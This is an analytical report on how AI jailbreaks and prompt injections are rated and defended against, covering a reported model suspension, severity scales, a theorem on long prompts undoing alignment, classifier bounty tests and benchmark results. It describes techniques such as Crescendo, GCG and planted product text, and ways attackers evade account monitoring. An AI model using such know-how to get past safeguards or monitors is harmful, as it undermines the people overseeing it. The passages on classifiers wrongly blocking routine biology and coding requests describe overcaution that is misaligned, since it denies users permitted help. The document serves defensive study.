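In the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. Computer security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though it can only work if developers respond to them.

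### Where a developer's permission stops

A developer's promise not to sue doesn't make an illegal act legal. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly prompting a model for some kinds of content may be a crime in some places even when the purpose is testing, especially with systems that generate images or video. Researchers who test for such content therefore need clear rules from governments as well as a contract.

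One developer can't give permission on behalf of another. A jailbreak that a tester finds under contract may also work on competitors' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that current non-disclosure agreements leave it unclear whether the tester may warn those competitors. Without a warning, people who use the other models remain at risk.

A lack of permission also doesn't settle whether a search was justified. OpenAI may be right that the New York Times broke its terms, but a publisher that needed the developer's consent to test a model would depend on the company it suspects of copying.

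When users jailbreak a chatbot in their own sessions, whether it counts as an attack depends a good deal on what they do with the output. A customer who gets the car dealer's chatbot to promise a refund and only laughs about it with friends does the dealer very little harm, but one who demands the money is trying to cheat the dealer.

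## How serious is a jailbreak that unlocks one narrow output?

In June 2026, a jailbreak that got Anthropic's new model to find some software vulnerabilities led the company to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak had bypassed a safeguard but argued that it had unlocked nothing dangerous. The US government had already acted as though the jailbreak might have unlocked something dangerous. There was no agreed way to measure the seriousness of a jailbreak at the time, and the industry has since proposed two.

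### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards were what kept these abilities from the public.

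Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. After the government learned of their report, it applied export controls to both models on June 12, three days after their release. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

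Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms.

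### Two readings of the same report

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin means that a jailbreak can get slightly past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it normally gets no further than this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then, including Amazon's, as minor.

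Anthropic supported this by testing other models, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and many other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique. Two models may both be able to find a vulnerability, but one that succeeds in one attempt out of 50 needs 25 times as many attempts on average as one that succeeds in half. Anthropic gives no success rates and does not say how much it told the other models about where to look. Someone who spent longer with the technique might also have obtained more than the Amazon researchers did.

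The government's decision shows that officials considered the risk serious, and they had reason to be cautious. On June 12, the joint review of the evidence had not yet happened. Fable 5 had been public for three days, its underlying model had exceptional hacking abilities, and there was a report of a flaw in its safeguards. In that situation, the vulnerabilities in the report may matter less than what else the same flaw could let through.

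Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the case as evidence that limited jailbreaks in high-risk subjects are still dangerous. But the shutdown shows only that the government was alarmed, not that anyone could have done harm with the jailbreak.

Anthropic's description of the unlocked behaviour as routine defensive work is also open to question. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk, but it lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block in Fable 5. The one demonstration in the Amazon report seems to be exploit development. If every model can write the same code, the jailbreak gives an attacker little extra help, but the classifiers still let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

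The end of the export controls does not show who was right, because by then officials had more evidence and a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is compatible with either side's view, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap.

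An outside test in July gives some support to Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

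That result applies only to this set of attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The test was also not designed to detect narrow jailbreaks. A technique that reliably unlocked only one very dangerous task would have worked on far fewer than three quarters of the requests.

### Anthropic's draft scale

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a joint project with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that they modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

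The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is, as before, the advantage over existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
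- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

The first axis, capability gain, depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to break into computers, while the third, ease of weaponisation, depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak could produce expert work and still score low on the third axis if only a skilled prompter could use it successfully.

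The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: None or Informational (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends regardless of the other scores. Without that rule, a famous one-line prompt that worked on every target could get a high rating even if it only gave people what they could already get from a free scanner.

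Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if there is no quick fix, if the jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other known ones, or if a single output is severe enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. Under the draft, one narrow output can therefore be rated very serious, but this depends on the assessors' judgment because the breadth score lowers the calculated level for narrow jailbreaks.

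### The same behaviour in 2021 and today

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example above, a jailbreak that finds the vulnerability would have been severe in December 2021 but scores zero today because the available tools have changed.

The gain from a jailbreak depends on the task as well as the date. Today the gain is zero for finding Log4Shell. If a jailbroken model could build an automated attack on organisations that still hadn't patched it, the gain would be measured against existing attack tools and might be different. SecurityBrief UK explains that a technique can also count as severe under the draft if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. A jailbreak can therefore provide some gain even when its output is available elsewhere, if getting it there takes weeks.

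A rating that depends on the date needs updating. If a developer leaves a severe jailbreak unfixed for long enough, other tools may match what it unlocks, and its rating will fall even though the developer has done nothing and attackers have benefited in the meantime. The rating can also rise, because a technique that scores zero on one model might work on a more capable successor and could unlock something there that no other tool can do. A zero is therefore a reason to give a jailbreak low priority, but not to stop testing for it.

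### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. In June testimony to a congressional subcommittee, which the Forum published, its executive director said it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the framework covers attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, and that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21.

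Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a framework for scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools or models | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
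| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

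The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a lower and an upper limit on that rating. This rates narrow jailbreaks better than simply adding the scores would. In a simple sum, a hypothetical jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on everything else would get 9 points, and one with the reverse scores would get only 3. With the limits, the first stays near the bottom of the scale because it offers nothing new, and the second can't fall to the bottom just because it is narrow and hard to use.

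The Forum still expects developers to handle even a jailbreak that scores zero, using their usual policies and standard security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Criminal services already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless it produces a better attack than those on sale.

The two ends of the capability gain axis use different comparisons. A 0 means the jailbroken model is no better than outside tools, while a 3 means it is as unrestricted as a model with no safeguards. A weak model with every safeguard removed could fit both descriptions, so the upper limit would only make sense here if the 0 took priority. A 3 also requires that the jailbreak do little damage to answer quality, and research on the jailbreak tax found that this damage depends heavily on the technique.

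Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 while the comment period is open, so for now the framework is better evidence of how large developers want to judge jailbreaks than of how they actually judge them.

### Who sets the baseline

Both scales depend on knowing what attackers can already do. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* called the choice of this baseline an open question and said companies might benefit from common practices. The new framework makes an answer more urgent, because an assessor who assumes attackers can already do a lot can reduce a jailbreak's rating to zero.

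Jailbroken models are the hardest case. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those models above $14,200. If assessors count a jailbroken Grok 4.5 as an existing tool, then unlocking the same help in Fable 5 adds almost nothing, because an attacker could get it elsewhere for less than $60. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* similarly warns that attackers can move to the next model when one refuses.

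If assessors don't count the help available from other jailbroken models, the rating ignores something attackers can use. But counting it would make every careful developer's rating depend on the weakest safeguards on the market. FAR.AI also measured whether models complied, not whether their help was equally good. Assessors would have to compare the quality of answers on the same task before treating one jailbroken model as a substitute for another.

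The baseline also depends on the attacker. A professional criminal may have paid tools, stolen data and experienced colleagues, while a beginner may have only a search engine. Anthropic's draft gives most weight to whether a jailbreak helps experts, which is reasonable for complex attacks. But that emphasis could underrate a jailbreak that gives thousands of beginners a skill experts already have.

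In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own comparison. A government body could make such comparisons more independently. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* describes a voluntary US programme for testing models' hacking ability before release. These tests might provide a common baseline for new models, although the White House had not confirmed which companies would take part. They would have to be repeated often, and they would cover criminal tools and older models only if the testers included them.

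### When narrow outputs add up

An attack on a company's network usually takes several steps, such as finding a way in, gaining higher privileges and copying data. Anthropic scores breadth partly because a broader technique is more likely to cover every step. A jailbreak that is universal by FAR.AI's definition may still not cover them all. If it had an independent 75% chance of working at each of five steps, it would have about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of working at all five.

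An attacker can also collect several narrow jailbreaks, one for each step. This takes more work than finding a universal jailbreak, but the result may be the same. If each level on Anthropic's scale were five times as serious as the one below, twenty-five Low findings would be as serious as one High finding, but a developer who rated each one separately would see only minor problems. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a rating when jailbreaks combine with other findings, but they can do this only if they notice the connection.

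The draft's rule for zero capability gain makes it harder to rate jailbreaks that are used together. Three jailbreaks might each unlock a task that a free tool already does, so each would be rated Informational on its own. Together they might let a model carry out the whole sequence automatically, which none of the tools can do and which could save an attacker days of work. The draft stops scoring when capability gain is zero but also allows assessors to raise ratings, so it should say whether they can do so in this case.

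How serious a jailbreak is depends largely on what counts as one jailbreak. Kumari describes Crescendo, a technique from Microsoft in which a series of apparently harmless questions leads a model towards restricted content, often in fewer than ten exchanges. Rating each question separately would miss the danger, so a sensible assessor would rate the whole conversation. The same applies when someone splits a task across several conversations or models.

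For many attackers, though, a jailbreak's breadth hardly matters. Someone who wants to break into one hospital needs one vulnerability in the software the hospital uses. Breadth indicates how many other victims the same technique could reach, which helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the technique could do to any one of them.

### Harms outside cybersecurity

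Both scales cover only cyberattacks and would be hard to extend directly to other subjects. In cybersecurity, publicity tends to help defenders. Once everyone knew about Log4Shell, companies could patch their software and scan for the flaw, so finding it again lost most of its value. Instructions for making a nerve agent don't become less dangerous in the same way when they become public, because there is no equivalent of a software patch. Scoring them at zero because they are already online would understate the danger.

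Availability is also harder to judge for such instructions than for software, where an assessor can run a scanner and see what it finds. The facts needed for a weapon may be spread across hundreds of public technical papers, and the model might contribute by choosing the right ones and correcting the mistakes. Whether this counts as a gain depends on how much a particular person could have done alone, and nobody can safely test that by letting people try.

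A rival scale avoids the baseline altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates techniques from 0 to 10 with the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV is the share of developers whose models the technique affects, BM is the share of models, RT is the share of subjects to which someone can adapt it, and FD is the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 80%. It scores 6.95.

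The quality score measures how much forbidden content a reply contains. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations among the subjects covered, so the scale extends well beyond cybersecurity.

The formula is especially unsuited to narrow jailbreaks. Suppose a technique works on one of ten models, from one of five developers, and can't be adapted to any other subject, but produces a perfect answer. It scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3), or 3.65, whether the answer is new and catastrophic or available in any library. Leaving out capability gain makes the scale easier to apply but removes the distinction that mattered most in the Fable 5 dispute.

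Copyright shows why one measure will not work for every harm. If a pirated copy of a novel is already easy to find online, a jailbreak that makes a model recite the book gives readers nothing new. The capability gain is zero, but the author can still object to the copy, as the songwriters did in the Munich case.

According to Kumari, Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or triggered an automated action, rather than by the technique alone. This approach suits the car dealer's chatbot discussed earlier. Its promise of a refund would score zero on a scale for cyberattacks, but it might be costly if the chatbot could issue payments. The same jailbreak could therefore be trivial in one product and serious in another. A business that uses a model needs to judge the consequences in its own product. The model's developer can't know about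 every product, so it still needs a general rating of the technique.

### Developers as judges of their own models

The companies behind these scales have a direct interest in low ratings, which can spare a developer an expensive fix, bad publicity or an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic published its draft scale soon after a dispute in which it mainly argued that the jailbreak added nothing, and that argument is decisive under the draft scale.

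This does not make the argument wrong. Developers know their models best, and if a scale treated every bypass as an emergency, the people who have to respond would soon ignore it. Anthropic's rule that assessors can't lower a calculated rating also prevents some bargaining. But a company that wanted a low rating could instead argue at the start that the capability gain is zero, after which the draft requires no further scoring. That judgment therefore needs more outside checking than the rest of the scale.

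Competition may provide part of this. Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, is a member of the Forum and a partner in Anthropic's draft. Companies that test each other's models have less reason to excuse a failure, although six large developers also share an interest in avoiding strict rules.

Forum membership does not guarantee strong safeguards. Google is a member, and FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in one of Google's models. The scale is also voluntary, so it does little about developers who choose not to use it. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, was not on the Forum's list of members in June.

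FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests four models under identical conditions and estimates what it would cost to jailbreak them. These estimates are easier to compare across companies than a developer's opinion of its own jailbreaks, but they do not measure how much damage a narrow output could do. An outside assessor could measure that for a jailbreak like Amazon's by giving the same task to the jailbroken model and to the best available alternatives, then reporting how often each succeeded and how much help it needed. If publishing the task would be dangerous, the developer could give the evidence to a government tester and publish only the success rates, the date and the list of tools.

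## What safeguards can do against a chosen output

A developer can try to stop a chosen output in four ways. Refusal training makes the model less likely to write it, and classifiers check the prompt and the reply. If the model is an agent, with tools such as email or a payment system, the developer can limit what those tools do. The developer can also monitor accounts for users who keep trying. Anthropic calls this layering defence in depth and does not expect any single layer to be perfect.

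How much each layer helps depends on the target.

| Target output | Refusal training | Content classifier | Limits on actions | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a weapon | Some help, but a prompt can undo it | Usually the strongest layer | No help once someone has read the text | Can detect a long search |
| A false refund promise | Little help | No help unless it checks the dealer's own rules | Strong, if a promise has no effect without approval | Can detect a customer who tries many prompts |
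| A planted recommendation | Little help | Little help | Some help, if the assistant can't buy anything by itself | Little help, because the shopper has done nothing unusual |
| An inbox copied to a stranger | Some help | Some help | Strong, if sending requires approval | Little help, for the same reason |

### Why a content filter misses a false promise

Suppose two car dealers' chatbots have the same conversation and both promise a refund, but only one of the dealers gives refunds. A classifier that reads only the conversation and the reply is equally likely to block either promise, so it can't reliably block the false one without also blocking the honest one. This problem doesn't arise with instructions for making a nerve agent, because they are dangerous whoever publishes them.

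A dealer that never gives refunds could in principle train a classifier on its own policy, as Anthropic trains some of its classifiers from written rules. A shop that accepts returns within 30 days has a harder problem, because the purchase date determines whether a promise to accept a return is correct. An ordinary program with access to the sales records can check that date more reliably than a language model.

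A planted recommendation is harder still to detect. When Kumar and Lakkaraju's optimised text pushed a $199 coffee machine to the top of the list, the reply looked like any other recommendation. The problem was that the assistant would have chosen another machine without the seller's text. The assistant's operator could run the request again with the sellers' free text removed and compare the two answers, but this roughly doubles the computation and discards honest descriptions that ought to affect the choice. A filter could instead look for suspicious text on the product page, though it would often miss fluent sales copy.

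### Why a long prompt can undo training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare can't protect a model from every prompt. They treat the distribution of the model's outputs as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has written a prompt. A score from −1 to +1 measures how well each sentence behaves. The theorem has three assumptions:

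- The weight α is above zero, however small.
- The average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt.
- When P₋ writes text, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averages more than β.

A prompt changes the weights of the two parts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues as P₋ after a prompt s are

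αP₋(s) / ((1 − α)P₊(s))

Each sentence that is typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^β. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, five such sentences multiply the odds by about 7 × 10¹⁰, which raises them from one in a billion to about 70 to 1. To bring the model's average score within ε of γ, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

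The guaranteed length grows with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. With β at 5, training that makes the bad part a thousand times rarer adds about 1.4 sentences to that length.

Wolf and colleagues also extend the result to some common precautions. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the guaranteed length in proportion to its own length, and the model's well-behaved replies in a conversation have a similar effect. Generating n replies and returning the best one adds only (log n)/β sentences, which is less than one for 100 replies if β is 5.

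Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to be disagreeable and used its text to prompt the normal version. The normal model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. However, the copy was only a stand-in for P₋, because nobody knows how to extract P₋ itself from a real model.

The theorem assumes that the model contains a part that behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that this part's text remains distinguishable from the rest. These assumptions are stronger than the behaviour having a probability above zero. The theorem also concerns an average score over sentences, so it does not guarantee that every exact string has a prompt that produces it.

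It covers only what the model itself writes. If an outside filter blocks reply y to prompt x with probability b(x, y), the user receives that reply with probability

p(y | x) × (1 − b(x, y))

A prompt can raise p(y | x) almost to 1 and still fail if the filter always blocks y. Returning the best of n replies gives weaker protection because the system must return one even if all are bad, whereas a filter can return nothing. But most filters are trained models that make mistakes, and an attacker can search for a prompt that gets past both the model and the filter. The theorem does not establish how hard that is, so that has to be measured in tests.

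### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters of this kind at Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token and can stop it partway.

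For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these classifiers. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

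None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. They believe that participants had mostly found weaknesses in the grading, and many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

This prototype was too strict for normal use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and limited the forbidden subject to chemical weapons. In an automated test, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more than before, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.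 The people in the bounty programme never attacked this version, so nobody has shown that it would have held up as well as the prototype.

Sharma and colleagues also tested each layer on a sample of the participants' prompts. Refusal training made little difference to the success rate, which was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with refusal training. Classifiers lowered it much more, to 2% with a classifier on prompts and 0.5% with classifiers on both prompts and replies. The 16% is low for an unprotected model, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

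*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each reply together with the prompt that led to it, which helps catch replies that look harmless by themselves but not in context. A first check, which takes very little computation, uses the protected model's internal activations. Only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that this check flags as suspicious goes on to a larger classifier.

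Participants this time had eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
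| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly uses less compute than the earlier design, but whether it is more robust is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%.

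Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the programme found some universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### One answer is easier to get than ten

These tests focus on universal jailbreaks because a beginner who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten independent steps that all need detailed answers, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who wants only one of those answers still has a 60% chance of getting it.

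Only four of the bounty reports included a successful jailbreak for the hardest question, while more than 30 included one for the easiest. A safeguard can therefore prevent every universal jailbreak and still provide little protection against one particular output.

Short targets also leave a classifier less time to stop the reply before the target is complete. During the 2025 test, an error in the deployment let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. That is a small part of a long set of instructions, but the strings that Zou and colleagues targeted averaged only 16 tokens. If a developer knows a forbidden string in advance and the system holds back enough of the reply to check it, an ordinary text search can catch the string before the user receives any of it. However, developers can't list every string that an attacker might choose.

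### The safety margin and its false alarms

A classifier scores each request or reply, and the system blocks any that reach a threshold set by the developer. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer dangerous requests and replies but blocks more harmless ones.

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes.

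Anthropic deliberately uses a safety margin, accepting that its classifiers will block more harmless requests. For Claude Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could release the model's other abilities widely without waiting for more precise classifiers. According to Fortune (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged at the launch that the system would initially block some harmless requests.

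The classifier that Anthropic added after the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging, secure coding and fixing known vulnerabilities as benign activities that its classifiers are not meant to block.

A user whose request is blocked usually still gets an answer. Anthropic explains that its safeguards check every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and can pass a blocked one to a less capable Opus model. This makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would be, although it's little help to someone who needs the stronger model.

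Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the widest margin, in biology, where almost all queries were blocked at launch, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no rate, so it is hard to tell whether the change made the safeguards less effective.

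Widening the margin on classifiers for weapons research and hacking would not protect the car dealer from false refund promises, because those promises aren't borderline cases of either. It would also block more requests from biology students and programmers.

### What FAR.AI's comparison leaves out

The clearest public comparison of safeguards across companies is FAR.AI's July 2026 test, which found cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. On each model, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. The experts'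 combinations included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, although the experts had not tailored their choices to either model.

The test also found no universal jailbreaks for the two strong models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result was probably not specific to one release. But a sample of 1,000 can't rule out rare successes. If the random combinations were a fair sample, up to 0.3% of all combinations, or 300,000 out of 100 million, could still be universal jailbreaks, at 95% confidence.

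The test also provides little evidence about resistance to one chosen output, mainly because it counts only universal jailbreaks. Suppose there are 20 forbidden requests and 20 jailbreaks, each of which unlocks a different request. Each jailbreak works on only 5% of the requests, so the model has no universal jailbreaks, yet an attacker could get any of the 20 outputs by choosing the right jailbreak.

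Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target model by repeatedly testing prompts on it or using its internals. They name GCG as an example, and PAIR also fits the description. People use these methods to search for a particular output. The researchers left them for later versions because they are often more complex and expensive, which is reasonable for a minimum standard. FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak of the two strong models would cost more than $14,200 to find therefore applies to a random search through known techniques, not to a search for one sentence.

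This measure covers weapons and cyberattacks, so a model could score perfectly and still promise refunds to everyone. Other general measures have the same gap. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* compares a model's safety score under normal conditions with its score under a fixed set of jailbreaks. The average score of 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points under the jailbreaks, but the result does not show which outputs became easier to get.

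### Planted instructions and repeated attempts

Prompt injection tests come closer to measuring a chosen output, because the attacker usually wants the agent to take a specific action. In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that none of the models resisted every attack. The attackers also had to keep the user from noticing, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the user to notice an attack. An approval step works better if an ordinary program, rather than the model, shows the user exactly what the agent is about to send or buy.

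Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, over 99% would have succeeded within 100 attempts. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and more attempts helped less on those.

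Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The post describes preventing prompt injection in general as impossible, but reports real progress in blocking it in specific cases.

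These rankings depend heavily on the test. In the same results, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, while attacks on the smaller Luna succeeded 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna. Familiarity with the attacks may also matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the organisers of Gray Swan's competition gave developers the attacks that people had used on their models. Developers can train on these examples, so a later model may do better on similar attacks than on new ones.

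OpenAI also reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. A developer that published only the first figure would make an agent seem much safer than it is. A single score per model also hides how success rates rise with repeated attempts, which only Anthropic showed among the four developers whose safety documents VentureBeat compared.

Account monitoring could reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. In the Opus 4.5 results, stopping attackers after ten attempts instead of 100 would have cut their success rate from 63% to about 34%. Monitoring should work best against people who search for jailbreaks in their own sessions, because a user with hundreds of requests blocked by classifiers is easy to find. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programmes had permission to keep trying, so those results don't reflect any protection from monitoring.

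Monitoring accounts for suspicious activity works less well when the attacker searches for a prompt elsewhere. Someone can run GCG on an open model, and the closed model's developer sees only the finished prompt, if the attacker ever uses it there. When an attacker plants text for other people's assistants to read, the requests come from the accounts of victims who have done nothing suspicious. The developer would have to notice that many unrelated users' assistants had read the same strange passage. That requires comparing content across accounts, which raises its own privacy problems.

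### Measuring the cost of an attack

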